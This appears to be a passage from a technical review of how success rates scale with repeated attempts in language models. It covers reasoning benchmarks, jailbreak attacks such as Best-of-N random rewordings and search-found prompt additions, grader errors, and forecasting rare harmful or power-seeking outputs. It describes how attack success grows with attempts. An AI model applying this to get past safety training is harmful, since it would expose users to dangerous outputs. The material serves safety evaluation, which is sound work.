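*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Chen Yang, 2026) tested whether these crossings are statistically significant. Neighbouring points on a pass@k curve are not independent, so separate error bars at each k cannot establish a crossing. Yang therefore required a confidence band over the whole curve to show the trained model ahead at some small k and behind at some larger k. Of nine public models tested at common limits on answer length, only one met this requirement, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for multiple tests.

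The length limit turned out to matter a lot. At 8,000 tokens (word fragments), one base model ran out of room on 30.6% of its answers, against 12.2% for its trained version, and every unfinished answer counted as wrong. The same pair showed no crossing at 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a statistically supported one at 32,000. Yang then ran four trained models on 1,060 new competition problems at the longest limit:

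| Trained model | Lead over base at k = 1 (points) | Lead at k = 128 (points) | Supported crossing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

The losses are real but much smaller than the gains at k = 1. In a more controlled experiment, Yang trained several models from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model and measured them up to k = 4,096 on 3,000 problems. All four reinforcement-learning runs fell behind the base near k = 200 and stayed behind, while a model trained on worked solutions stayed ahead of the base throughout.

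In theory, the curves need not cross. If training reaches the ideal compromise between earning reward and staying close to the base model, it multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by the same factor F on every problem. When p is small, p itself also rises by a factor of about F, so the trained model's failure rate after k attempts roughly equals the base model's after Fk attempts. The exponent therefore stays the same, and the curves never cross.

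The base and trained models' curves can cross if training also sharpens the model, making its already likely answers more likely. As a simple case, let a small p become C · p^s, with s above 1. The share of problems with p below x was proportional to x^b before training and is proportional to x^(b/s) afterwards. Because the exponent is smaller after training, the base model solves more problems given enough attempts.

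Chen Yang found that training can affect problems with the same p differently, which that account doesn't allow for. The base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL-1.5B solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Success rates on the hard problems rose on average. The loss at large k came from 2–3% of the problems that the base model could solve, on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. Training adds a plateau to the failure curve instead of flattening its slope. The plateau may end at larger k, since some of these problems may be very hard for the trained model but not impossible.

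Part of the cause may be the small number of answers the model writes for each training problem. At a success rate of p = 1%, all eight answers in a group are wrong 92% of the time, so training usually has no correct answer to reinforce, while updates from other problems keep changing the model. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, found that the losses were concentrated on such problems. Keeping the model close to its base on them improved both pass@1 and the results at large k. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves a limit on such fixes in a mathematical model where problems share solution strategies. Once the strategies have specialised, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem. This theorem is compatible with Zhou's result because the curves don't have to cross unless the loss reaches the hardest problems.

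The effect also varies with the task and the model. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found a crossing on competition mathematics for a 7-billion-parameter model but not for a 32-billion one, while on logic puzzles training expanded what both could solve. On recall of facts, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that trained models led clearly up to k = 64, with the gap narrowing towards k = 256. The clearest counterexample is *AuXSpec* (2026), in which a 27-billion-parameter model learned to write formal specifications for programs. Reinforcement learning raised its score at k = 256 from 85.7% to 96.3%, and the trained model was ahead of the original at every k.

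However, apparent solutions to problems that only the trained model solves need checking. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with their starting models, using eight attempts per problem. When the starting model often ran out of tokens, most of the change came from whether answers finished within the token limit. When it had enough tokens, the gain came from the trained model more often being right on problems the starting model could already solve. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang resampled them or read the answers.

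### Spreading attempts over many problems

A hard tail also affects how best to divide a fixed number of attempts among a large pool of problems. Meir and colleagues' method, called reset-and-discard, tries every unsolved problem once per round. They prove that, when it isn't known how hard each problem is, this method solves more problems on average than any other way of allocating independent attempts.

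On GSM8K, a small Llama model solved 81% of the problems in the first round. With the same number of attempts, it solved only 34% when it kept trying each problem until it succeeded before moving on. On SWE-bench Lite, working in rounds solved as many problems as this baseline with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts. The baseline is weak, however, because a single impossible bug can use up all the remaining attempts. A cap of ten attempts per problem would solve just as many problems as ten full rounds, with the same number of attempts, but working in rounds doesn't require choosing the cap in advance.

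The rounds also provide a cheap estimate of b. If R_n problems remain after n rounds, the Beta model implies

R_n / (R_n − R_(n+1)) ≈ n/b + constant,

so plotting this ratio against n gives a line with slope 1/b. For Llama-3.1-8B on the coding benchmark HumanEval, 15 rounds gave b = 0.34 ± 0.01, in line with the 0.34 from the full curve. Meir and colleagues give no exponent for Llama-3.3-70B or gpt-oss-20b, which solved nearly all 164 problems within a few rounds. Stronger models need harder or larger benchmarks before anyone can measure their hard tails.

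### Unsolved problems and faulty checkers

Any method that fits a distribution relies on an assumption about problems with no successes. Under a Beta model with α = 0.35 and β = 5, a problem with 100 failed attempts and no successes has an expected p of 0.33% and a 56% chance of being solved within the next 1,000 attempts. These estimates may be reasonable for a hard problem but are badly wrong for an impossible one. Levi's ceiling on pass@k allows for impossible problems, while the Beta model of Kazdan and colleagues does not. There is nothing to fit when no problem has any successes, as with the Pythia models, which all failed every CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts.

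Sometimes a faulty checker makes a problem impossible to solve. In the 2024 data, Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts at only one GSM8K problem, and Brown and colleagues found that its answer key was wrong. They also ran known correct solutions through the CodeContests tests, and at least one failed on 35 of 122 problems. On SWE-bench Lite, the tests for 11.3% of the problems gave inconsistent results for the same code.

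Wrongly accepted answers distort the curve in the other direction. If a checker accepts a fraction f of wrong answers, the measured success rate is at least f on every problem, even an impossible one, so the failure curve becomes exponential once k is well past 1/f. Answers to the AIME, a mathematics competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would match the correct answer at least once in 1,000 attempts on 63% of the problems.

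Models don't guess uniformly, and manual checks suggest that luck explains only a small part of the results. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct GSM8K answers and judged it sound in over 90% of cases. Yue and colleagues checked the hardest problems that the base model had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems and five of six AIME problems.

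In practical use, false acceptances matter more as p falls. If the checker accepts every right answer and a fraction f of wrong ones, the first accepted answer is right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p) · f).

With f = 0.1%, the chance that an accepted answer is correct is 99% for a problem with p = 10%, 50% at p = 0.1% and 9% at p = 0.01%. Further attempts don't improve these odds, so accepted answers are least likely to be correct on the problems that only a very long run can solve. Meir and colleagues prove that reset-and-discard remains the best way to allocate attempts as long as the checker's two error rates add up to less than one, but that result concerns the order of attempts, not the reliability of accepted answers.

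Without an automatic checker, most of the gain from repeated attempts disappears. Brown and colleagues chose among Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MATH answers by majority vote and with a separate model that scores answers. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the largest improvement in accuracy from any selection method was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A majority vote cannot select a correct answer that appears only once in a thousand attempts.

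## Attack success over many attempts

Since 2024, researchers have described the failure curve for attacks as a power law, as a power law that becomes exponential when the attack is strong, and as a curve whose exponent keeps rising. Developers can often run only a hundred or a thousand test attempts per request, so their conclusions about an attacker who makes ten thousand depend on which description they use.

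### Random rewordings and a power law

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to give an answer it would normally refuse. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested a simple method. They sent the same harmful request repeatedly, with random surface changes each time, until an automated grader flagged an answer as harmful or they reached a limit of 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and speech. The 159 requests came from HarmBench, a standard test set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in the original wording. With random changes, the attack success rate was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000.

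These attempts are nearly independent, because each one uses a new wording and gets a new answer regardless of earlier refusals. When Hughes and colleagues sent wordings that had already worked again, the average success rate ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A request's single-attempt success rate, p, is therefore an average over chance in both the wording and the answer. Most models were also vulnerable to roughly the same requests (rank correlations between models were typically 0.6 to 0.8), so the hard tail depends partly on the requests themselves.

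Hughes and colleagues fitted a · k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts, to the negative logarithm of the attack success rate. The fit was close for many models, with similar values of b but very different values of a. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates at 100 and 10,000 attempts imply that b is about 0.28, and if the same law continued, 100,000 attempts would succeed on 88% of requests. To test the law, the researchers fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate at 10,000. The average error for text was 4.4 percentage points, but the predictions were consistently too low for models with high final success rates. The curve for GPT-4o also bent slightly below the fitted power law, which means that attacks succeeded on more requests than the law implies.

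Some of that error may come from how Hughes and colleagues estimated the curve. Each run stopped at its first success, so a request that first succeeded on attempt 200 left a record of 199 failures and one success. To estimate success at smaller k, they drew attempts from this record in random order, which on average moves the success to an earlier position. For a request with p = 1%, the true chance of success within ten attempts is 9.6%, but this procedure gives about 27% on average. The bias disappears at the largest k, so the estimated curve is too flat, and extending it gives predictions that are too low.

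The grading introduced a different distortion. People reviewed every flagged answer and changed false alarms to failures, but by then the run had stopped, so the request got no further attempts. Hughes and colleagues attribute the plateaus in the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 to this regrading rather than to any limit on what the attack could achieve.

Llama 3 8B was also the main exception to the power law. In Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis of the same data, its failure curve fell faster than any power law. They attribute this to a lack of very resistant requests, which would have slowed the decline. Every request succeeded within the permitted attempts. This fits the mixture explanation well, but the sample had only 159 requests, and Llama 3 8B might still resist some requests in a larger set.

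### Predicting from a hundred attempts

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, applied the Beta model to attacks under the name SABER. Like Kazdan and colleagues, they fit the Beta parameters α and β to the raw success counts. They then start from the measured attack success rate after n attempts per request and extend it using only α:

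ASR(k) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) · (n/k)^α.

Starting from a measured point reduces the damage if the true distribution isn't quite a Beta.

The main test of SABER used the same 159 HarmBench requests, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and two automated graders. The three attacks were random rewordings, text added to the prompt by a model trained to write it, and full rewrites by another trained model. Over the twelve combinations, SABER used results from 100 attempts to predict the attack success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. For random rewordings against GPT-4.1-mini, for example, the true rate on one grader was 92.6%, while SABER predicted 89.4% and the baseline predicted 77.2%.

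The baseline uses each request's observed success rate as p in 1 − (1 − p)^k, so it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. Its large error shows how much of the later success comes from such requests. But the baseline is fairly easy to beat, and the 12.04 is not the error of the straight-line fit that Hughes and colleagues used.

An average error in percentage points also hides the relative error in the predicted share of requests that resist every attempt. For rewrites against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as judged by one of the graders, SABER predicted that 3.6% of requests would resist 1,000 attempts, and the true figure was 1.3%. The error was only 2.3 points, but the predicted failure rate was 2.7 times the true one. Nine of the twelve predictions put attack success too low, two put it too high and one was exact at 100%. SABER would be expected to underestimate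 attack success if real failure curves become steeper after the first hundred attempts than a Beta distribution allows.

The fitted α is the exponent b, so a small α means that risk grows slowly at large k. In one passage, however, Feng and colleagues describe a small α as fast growth.

Because attacks differ in α, an attack that works better on the first attempt can fall behind after more attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the trained additions worked better than random rewordings on the first attempt, but the rewordings had overtaken them by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the rewordings had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and the additions on 75.2%. In the mixture, the additions have a higher average p, but they almost never work on a larger share of requests. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports another pair of attacks whose order reversed with the number and arrangement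 of attempts. A ranking of attacks or defences is therefore incomplete unless it gives the number of attempts.

### An exponential turn under stronger attacks

Halder and colleagues studied stronger attacks, in which an automated search finds text that, when added to a request, makes a model more likely to comply. They then sampled many answers and plotted the attack success rate in the same way as Hughes and colleagues. The plot was close to a straight line when the added text was weak or absent, but curved downward when it was strong. To fit the curved plot, they needed their formula's exponential factor, e^(−μk). They report the same general pattern for models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, two search methods, and both HarmBench and AdvBench, another standard set of harmful requests.

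The model's strength also mattered. The curve for a model they call GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed approximately straight even under attack, while the curve for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct departed substantially from a straight line. They conclude that the curve's shape depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

In their interpretation, a strong addition gives even the most resistant request a minimum success rate per attempt. That would make limiting attempts a less effective defense. Under a power law with b = 0.3, an attacker needs ten times as many attempts to halve the share of requests that have not yet succeeded, so a limit of a few thousand attempts can block many of them. With a minimum success rate of 0.1%, the most resistant request has a 37% chance of failing on all of 1,000 attempts and less than a 0.005% chance of failing on all of 10,000.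 A limit would block it only if it were well below 1,000.

Halder and colleagues also offer a theory of the floor's origin, based on the physics of disordered magnets. The theory treats an answer as a random draw from a rugged landscape with many valleys, some of them unsafe. The added text tilts the landscape towards the unsafe valleys. Some requests remain almost perfectly safe under a slight tilt, but none do under a strong one. A simple mechanism could therefore produce a floor, but the curve alone cannot confirm that this mechanism is the cause.

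Direct evidence for a floor would be a distribution of p that stops above zero. Halder and colleagues show that the search-based attack raises the lower end of this distribution for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. But in any finite set of requests, the lowest p is above zero unless some requests are impossible, so the measured distribution always seems to have a floor.

### An exponent that keeps rising

Marco Biroli's *Escaping Alignment*, from September 2026, disputes both accounts. In this model, the logarithm of p follows a bell curve across prompts, so p itself is log-normal. Let ln p have mean −m and standard deviation σ. After k attempts, the prompts that remain are mostly those with p below about 1/k, which lie at least (ln k − m)/σ standard deviations below the median. A bell curve thins out faster the further one moves from its centre, so each tenfold increase in k removes a larger fraction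 of the remaining prompts than the last. For large k the local exponent is roughly

(ln k − m) / σ².

This grows without limit, but only as fast as the logarithm of k, so the failure curve falls faster than any power law but more slowly than an exponential.

Like Halder and colleagues, Biroli gives a physical explanation. It treats each answer as a chance crossing of an energy barrier, and each random change to the prompt selects a different barrier. When the attacker samples one answer per variant, the barriers and the random changes affect the failure curve only through each prompt's average p. A good fit to that curve is therefore evidence for the log-normal spread but provides little evidence about barriers.

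The experiments used five open models with 3 billion to 9 billion parameters. Most of the attacks added random noise to a model's internal representation of the prompt, with a strength chosen separately for each model. Two safety-trained Qwen2.5 models received 400 AdvBench prompts each, and the other three received 100 each. For each of the 400 prompts, Biroli made 100 random variants and sampled 300 answers to each variant. A separate run on the two Qwen models used 10,000 new variants per prompt and sampled one answer to each.

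On the 3-billion-parameter model, the local exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after a few hundred. This range overstates the case against a power law. Any failure curve is nearly flat while attacks have succeeded on very few prompts, and the initial 0.1 is about twice the average p of 4.4%. On the plot that Hughes and colleagues use, the exponent at two attempts would be about 0.4. The values above 2 come from the part of the curve where very few prompts remain unbroken.

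The larger Qwen model gives cleaner evidence, because no single prompt contributes more than half of its failure rate at any k up to 5,000. These are its local exponents according to two automated graders, Granite Guardian and the stricter HarmBench classifier:

| Attempts (k) | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, Granite | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Measured, HarmBench | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
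| Log-normal model, HarmBench | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

The Beta model's local exponent also rises at first, but it levels off once k is well above β, while the measured exponents are still rising at 3,000 attempts. By the HarmBench figures, a tenfold increase in attempts would divide the failure rate by 1.7 at the slope measured at 100 attempts, and by 4.5 at the slope measured at 3,000. Extending the curve from its slope at 100 attempts would greatly overestimate how many prompts still fail after many more attempts.

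Biroli tested this by fitting each model to 100 variants per prompt and predicting the failure rate for up to 10,000. The table shows average errors, converted from a logarithmic scale into typical factors, so 1.00 would be a perfect prediction. In the rows labelled "both", an answer counts as harmful only if both graders flag it.

| Model and grader | Log-normal | Beta | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
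| Qwen 3B, Granite | 1.22 | 1.64 | about 20 |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 1.04 | 1.55 | 2.62 |
| Qwen 3B, both | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.72 |
| Qwen 7B, Granite | 1.23 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Qwen 7B, HarmBench | 1.07 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| Qwen 7B, both | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The log-normal model was the most accurate in every row. The Beta model was equally accurate up to about 300 attempts on the smaller Qwen model, and on the larger one the two models' accuracy began to differ within a few hundred attempts. The Beta model's good results at 1,000 attempts in the SABER tests are therefore compatible with its larger errors at 10,000.

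However, the log-normal fit used 300 answers to each of 100 variants, or 30,000 answers per prompt, three times as many as the run it predicted. The test shows that the model describes the spread of p well and also applies to new variants, but it doesn't show that a developer with only 100 answers per prompt would see the same advantage.

Biroli also tested the model on prompts it had not been fitted to. In 20 random splits, he fitted it to half of the prompts and predicted the failure curve of the other half. With the stricter labels, the typical error was a factor of 1.05 to 1.16, compared with 1.27 to 1.61 for the Beta model. With Granite's labels on the smaller Qwen model, the error was almost a factor of three, because one or two prompts determined the end of each half's curve. A further test with 200 HarmBench prompts favoured the log-normal model under Granite's labels but couldn't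 distinguish between the models under the stricter labels, because no attack succeeded in 1,950 attempts for at least 86 of the prompts.

The spread σ depends on the attack as well as the model. As Biroli strengthened the noise on the smaller Qwen model, σ fell from 1.60 to about 0.5–0.7. A smaller σ means the prompts are more alike, and a set of identical prompts has an exponential failure curve. A stronger attack could therefore make the curve look more exponential without creating a floor.

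Safety training has the opposite effect. As graded by Granite, a version of Qwen2.5-7B without safety training gave a harmful answer to the typical prompt about half the time, with a σ of only 0.32. Under noise of the same strength, the safety-trained version did so 1.2% of the time, with a σ of 1.76. Training thus lowered the typical success rate and made success rates vary much more between prompts, creating most of the tail of hard prompts that slows the attacker down.

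### Disagreement over what counts as harmful

All of these curves depend on a grader that decides which answers are harmful. In Biroli's experiments, the Granite grader flagged 4.4% of 12 million answers from the smaller Qwen model as harmful, while the HarmBench grader flagged 0.3% of the same answers. In a blind check of 500 answers from the 10,000-variant run, a human reader agreed with 14% of Granite's flags and 79% of HarmBench's. Where both graders had flagged an answer, the reader agreed 88% of the time.

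Granite's false alarms matter most at the far end of the curve. On the 20 most resistant prompts, the reader judged only 2 of 97 answers flagged by Granite alone to be harmful. The measured p for these prompts, about 1.4%, is therefore mostly Granite's error rate. This error rate puts a floor under the measured p, as a faulty checker does for mathematics problems.

Harmful answers that the graders miss may be an even larger problem. The reader found 3 harmful answers, about 3%, among 96 that both graders had passed. The graders passed 3.8 million of the run's 4 million answers, so that rate implies about 120,000 missed harmful answers, compared with about 29,000 that at least one grader caught. The sample is small, and the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%, but even at 1% the graders would have missed more harmful answers than they caught. Biroli found that a log-normal spread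 fits under either grader's labels and under their combination, which supports the shape of the curve, but the level of p as a person would judge it remains quite uncertain.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports that repeating requests unchanged appeared to succeed for 100% of them when the check only looked for refusal phrases. The rate fell to 50% when a language model graded the answers, and to 42% in an informal manual review. The study leaves open whether the extra successes from repeated sampling are all real lapses or include incoherent answers that get past the grader. If many are incoherent, part of any measured curve reflects the grader's errors.

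Halder and colleagues graded answers with another language model, Mistral-7B. If it wrongly flags answers to resistant requests at a steady rate, that alone could make the curve turn exponential. A human check of flagged answers to the most resistant requests, like the one Biroli ran, would show how much of the turn is real.

### Running out of hard prompts

With a finite set of prompts, the average failure rate can start to fall exponentially even if the grader is perfect and p has no floor in the wider population. For example, if three prompts have p = 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005, their average failure rate is 52% after 10 attempts, 20% after 100 and 0.2% after 1,000. It falls by a factor of about 2.5 over the first tenfold increase in attempts and about 90 over the next.

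During the first increase, the middle task gives way while the hardest mostly holds out, so the average falls slowly. During the second, the hardest task gives way too, and no harder one is left to replace it. From then on the average is just a third of that task's own exponential. Adding a fourth task with p = 0.0005 postpones the turn:

| Attempts (k) | Three tasks | Four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 64% |
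| 100 | 20% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 15% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.2% |

Between 100 and 1,000 attempts, the three-task curve collapses, while the four-task curve falls by a factor of about 2.5. The four-task curve collapses at the next step.

Biroli attributes the exponential turn in attack data to this effect. For the most resistant prompt on the smaller Qwen model, 1/p is about 110 attempts with Granite's labels. The measured failure curve follows the log-normal model up to roughly that point, then departs from it as the local exponent jumps from about 2 to about 100. With HarmBench's labels, the most resistant prompts have a much lower p. The log-normal model predicts the turn at about 20,000 attempts, and the measured curve shows no turn within 10,000.

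Biroli got more direct evidence by drawing random subsets of the 400 prompts, 300 for each subset size, and plotting their failure curves with Granite's labels. Each curve followed the common curve until the subset's most resistant prompt dominated it, which happened later for larger subsets. If there were a real floor, this point would stop moving later once the subsets were large enough to contain prompts close to the floor. The result therefore counts against any floor that 400 prompts could reveal, but not against a lower one. Since Granite's flags on the most resistant prompts are mostly false alarms, the test is better evidence of how finite sets behave than of how safe this model is.

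These results don't settle what happened in Halder and colleagues' experiments. Biroli's model assumes that every attempt applies a random change drawn in the same way. It excludes attacks that search for an effective addition to the prompt, which Halder and colleagues used, so its log-normal spread may not hold for their experiments. The finite-set effect doesn't require that spread and applies to any list of prompts with fixed success rates and independent attempts, including repeated samples from a prompt with a fixed addition.

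The effect would also produce much of the pattern that Halder and colleagues report. A strong attack on a weak model raises p for every request, so even the most resistant request is broken before the experiment ends and the curve turns exponential. If the attack is weak or the model strong, the most resistant requests are still unbroken when the experiment ends, and the curve still looks like a power law. A floor would produce the same contrast, so the contrast is not good evidence for either explanation. The narrower spread of p under stronger attacks could also contribute.

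Repeating the subset test on their data could help to tell these explanations apart. If the population has a power-law tail with exponent b and no floor, the lowest p in a set of P requests is typically proportional to P^(−1/b). Removing half of the requests at random would then make the turn come earlier by a factor of 2^(1/b), which is about ten when b = 0.3 and two when b = 1. If a floor causes the turn and many requests in the set are close to that floor, removing a random half of the set would hardly move the turn.

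## Forecasting rare failures from small samples

A developer might test a model on a few thousand queries before releasing it to users who will send billions. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day. When a single failure could be catastrophic, the developer needs to know about the most dangerous query that anyone will send, which is probably not in the test set.

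Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how dangerous a model will be when it receives many more queries than were tested. A query that produced a safe answer in testing still has some chance of producing a harmful one. This chance, which they call the elicitation probability, is the single-attempt success rate p with a harmful output counted as a success. Because p differs between queries even if every answer in the test was safe, the highest values in the test may indicate how high p will go among many more queries.

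### The largest of many draws

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest of many random draws. Hydrologists use it to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from shorter records. Let S(x) be the share of draws that exceed x. The largest of n independent draws is below x only if all n of them are, which has probability

(1 − S(x))^n ≈ e^(−n·S(x)).

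The result depends on S only where it is around 1/n, so the bulk of the distribution hardly matters. Different upper tails lead to different forms:

| Upper tail, S(x) | Typical largest of n draws | Limiting form |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, e^(−x) | about ln n | Gumbel |
| Power law, x^(−α) | proportional to n^(1/α) | Fréchet |
| Reaches zero at a maximum M, like (M − x)^α | below M by a gap proportional to n^(−1/α) | Weibull |

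In the exponential case, substituting x = ln n + z turns n·S(x) into e^(−z). The largest draw is therefore below ln n + z with probability e^(−e^(−z)), which is the Gumbel distribution. Taking ten times as many draws shifts this distribution up by ln 10, or about 2.3, without changing its spread.

By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if the largest of n independent draws settles into a fixed shape as n grows, apart from shifting and stretching, that shape must be Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull. The largest of 1,000 draws is also the largest of ten maxima from 100 draws each, so taking the largest of several draws from the limiting shape must give the same shape back, and only these three families have that property.

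For some distributions, no rescaling makes the maximum settle into a limiting shape. The maximum of draws from a geometric distribution keeps jumping between whole numbers, and when a tail falls as slowly as 1/ln x, the maximum varies too widely. The theorem also assumes that all the draws come from one distribution. Even when it applies, convergence can be slow. The normal distribution belongs to the Gumbel family, but its tail is always slightly lighter than exponential. On a plot of log probability against value, a straight line through its one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 points puts the one-in-a-billion point at 7.7 standard deviations, when the true value is 6.0.

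### A line through the ten highest scores

Because p cannot exceed 1, Jones and colleagues first convert it into a score that can take any value:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score is −2.6 when p is one in a million, 0 when p is 37% and 4.6 when p is 99%. They assume that the scores have a Gumbel-type upper tail, so that ln S(ψ) is close to a straight line for high scores. The forecast then takes four steps:

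1. Estimate p for each of m test queries and convert it to a score.
2. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line by least squares.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, read off the score and convert it back to a probability.

If Q(n) is the value of p that one query in n exceeds, the straight line implies

−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−b),

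which is a power law in the number of queries. For example, suppose that one test query in 100 has a p above one in a million and one in 1,000 has a p above one in 10,000. The negative logarithm has fallen by a third, and it falls by another third with each further factor of ten. The forecast is therefore 0.2% for the most dangerous query in 10,000, 1.7% for 100,000 and 6.5% for a million.

Hughes and colleagues used the same formula to relate an average attack success rate to the number of repeated attempts. Here, the formula relates the p of a single extreme query to the number of different queries.

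The theorem doesn't guarantee a straight line over the range a test covers. Jones and colleagues argue for one by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's average loss falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. They make the comparison because searching more queries is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy is loose, so the case for the method rests on its results.

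### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments tested four Claude models on 19 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each request. Jones and colleagues mostly measured p as the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, because this takes only a single run of the model. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

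Their baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores, not just the highest. This makes −ln p log-normal, unlike Biroli's model of attacks, where p itself is log-normal. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a tenfold error.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among n queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
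| Chance of any harmful output from n queries, each answered once | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line beat the baseline each time, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Its forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The line's average error fell from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. The baseline hardly improved, because more data from the middle of a distribution don't correct a wrong assumption about its tail. The baseline also underestimated the highest p 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

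A second set of experiments measured the probability, p, that a model given one of 100,000 system prompts would choose a power-seeking, self-preserving or self-copying action in multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest p were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. When no tested prompt had a p above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the average error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the baseline.

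In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for the key word. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the possible error was limited because 100 answers per query are too few to measure a p much below 1%. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed 50%.

None of these forecasts reached beyond three factors of ten. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would take six.

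### Opposite ends of the same distribution

The average failure rate after many attempts depends on the hard tail, while the worst-case risk depends on the queries with the highest p. For the average failure rate to follow a power law, the share of tasks with p below x must be proportional to x^b. For the worst-case risk to follow the straight line, the share of queries with −ln p below x must be proportional to x^(1/b), with a separate value of b. Because −ln p is nearly the same as 1 − p when p is near 1, the two conditions are close to mirror images.

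In a Beta distribution, α sets the exponent near p = 0 and β sets it near p = 1, where the highest p among n queries approaches 1 with a gap proportional to n^(−1/β). The two parameters are independent, so a failure curve at large k reveals almost nothing about the most dangerous query. Training that lowers p from 10^(−5) to 10^(−8) on the most resistant half of requests would greatly slow a persistent attacker but leave the worst query as dangerous as before. Fixing only the few most dangerous queries would reduce the danger of the worst query but barely slow a persistent attacker.

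If n users each send a different random query once, the chance that all the answers are safe is (1 − average p)^n, where p is a query's chance of producing a harmful answer. This chance falls exponentially with n even if p varies widely between queries, because no query is sent twice. A few dangerous queries can still account for most of the average.

In the misuse experiments, the fixed sentences usually had a very low p even for the worst queries, far from the region near p = 1 where the theorem would support a straight line. If no query in the population had a p above 10%, for example, the scores would have a ceiling, and a long extrapolation would eventually predict scores that are too high.

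### Estimating chances too small to sample

All of this requires an estimate of p for each query, and ordinary sampling needs many times 1/p answers to produce that estimate. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a related problem in which the randomness comes from the input rather than from sampling the output. They fed random text to small models with one to four layers and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. The true probabilities, which they established with 4.3 billion runs, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

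Importance sampling draws from an altered distribution in which the rare event is common, then corrects for the alteration. If half of the altered inputs trigger the event, and each of those is 100,000 times more likely under the altered distribution than under the original, the estimate is 0.5/100,000, or five in a million. The alternative, activation extrapolation, can estimate the probability without finding an input that triggers the event. Its best version splits each recorded internal state of the model into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumes the two parts are independent.

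Importance sampling was the more accurate of the two methods, and both were more accurate than ordinary sampling. But importance sampling fails when inputs that trigger the rare output are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. The probability of a particular hash is easy to work out, even though nobody can find an input that produces it.

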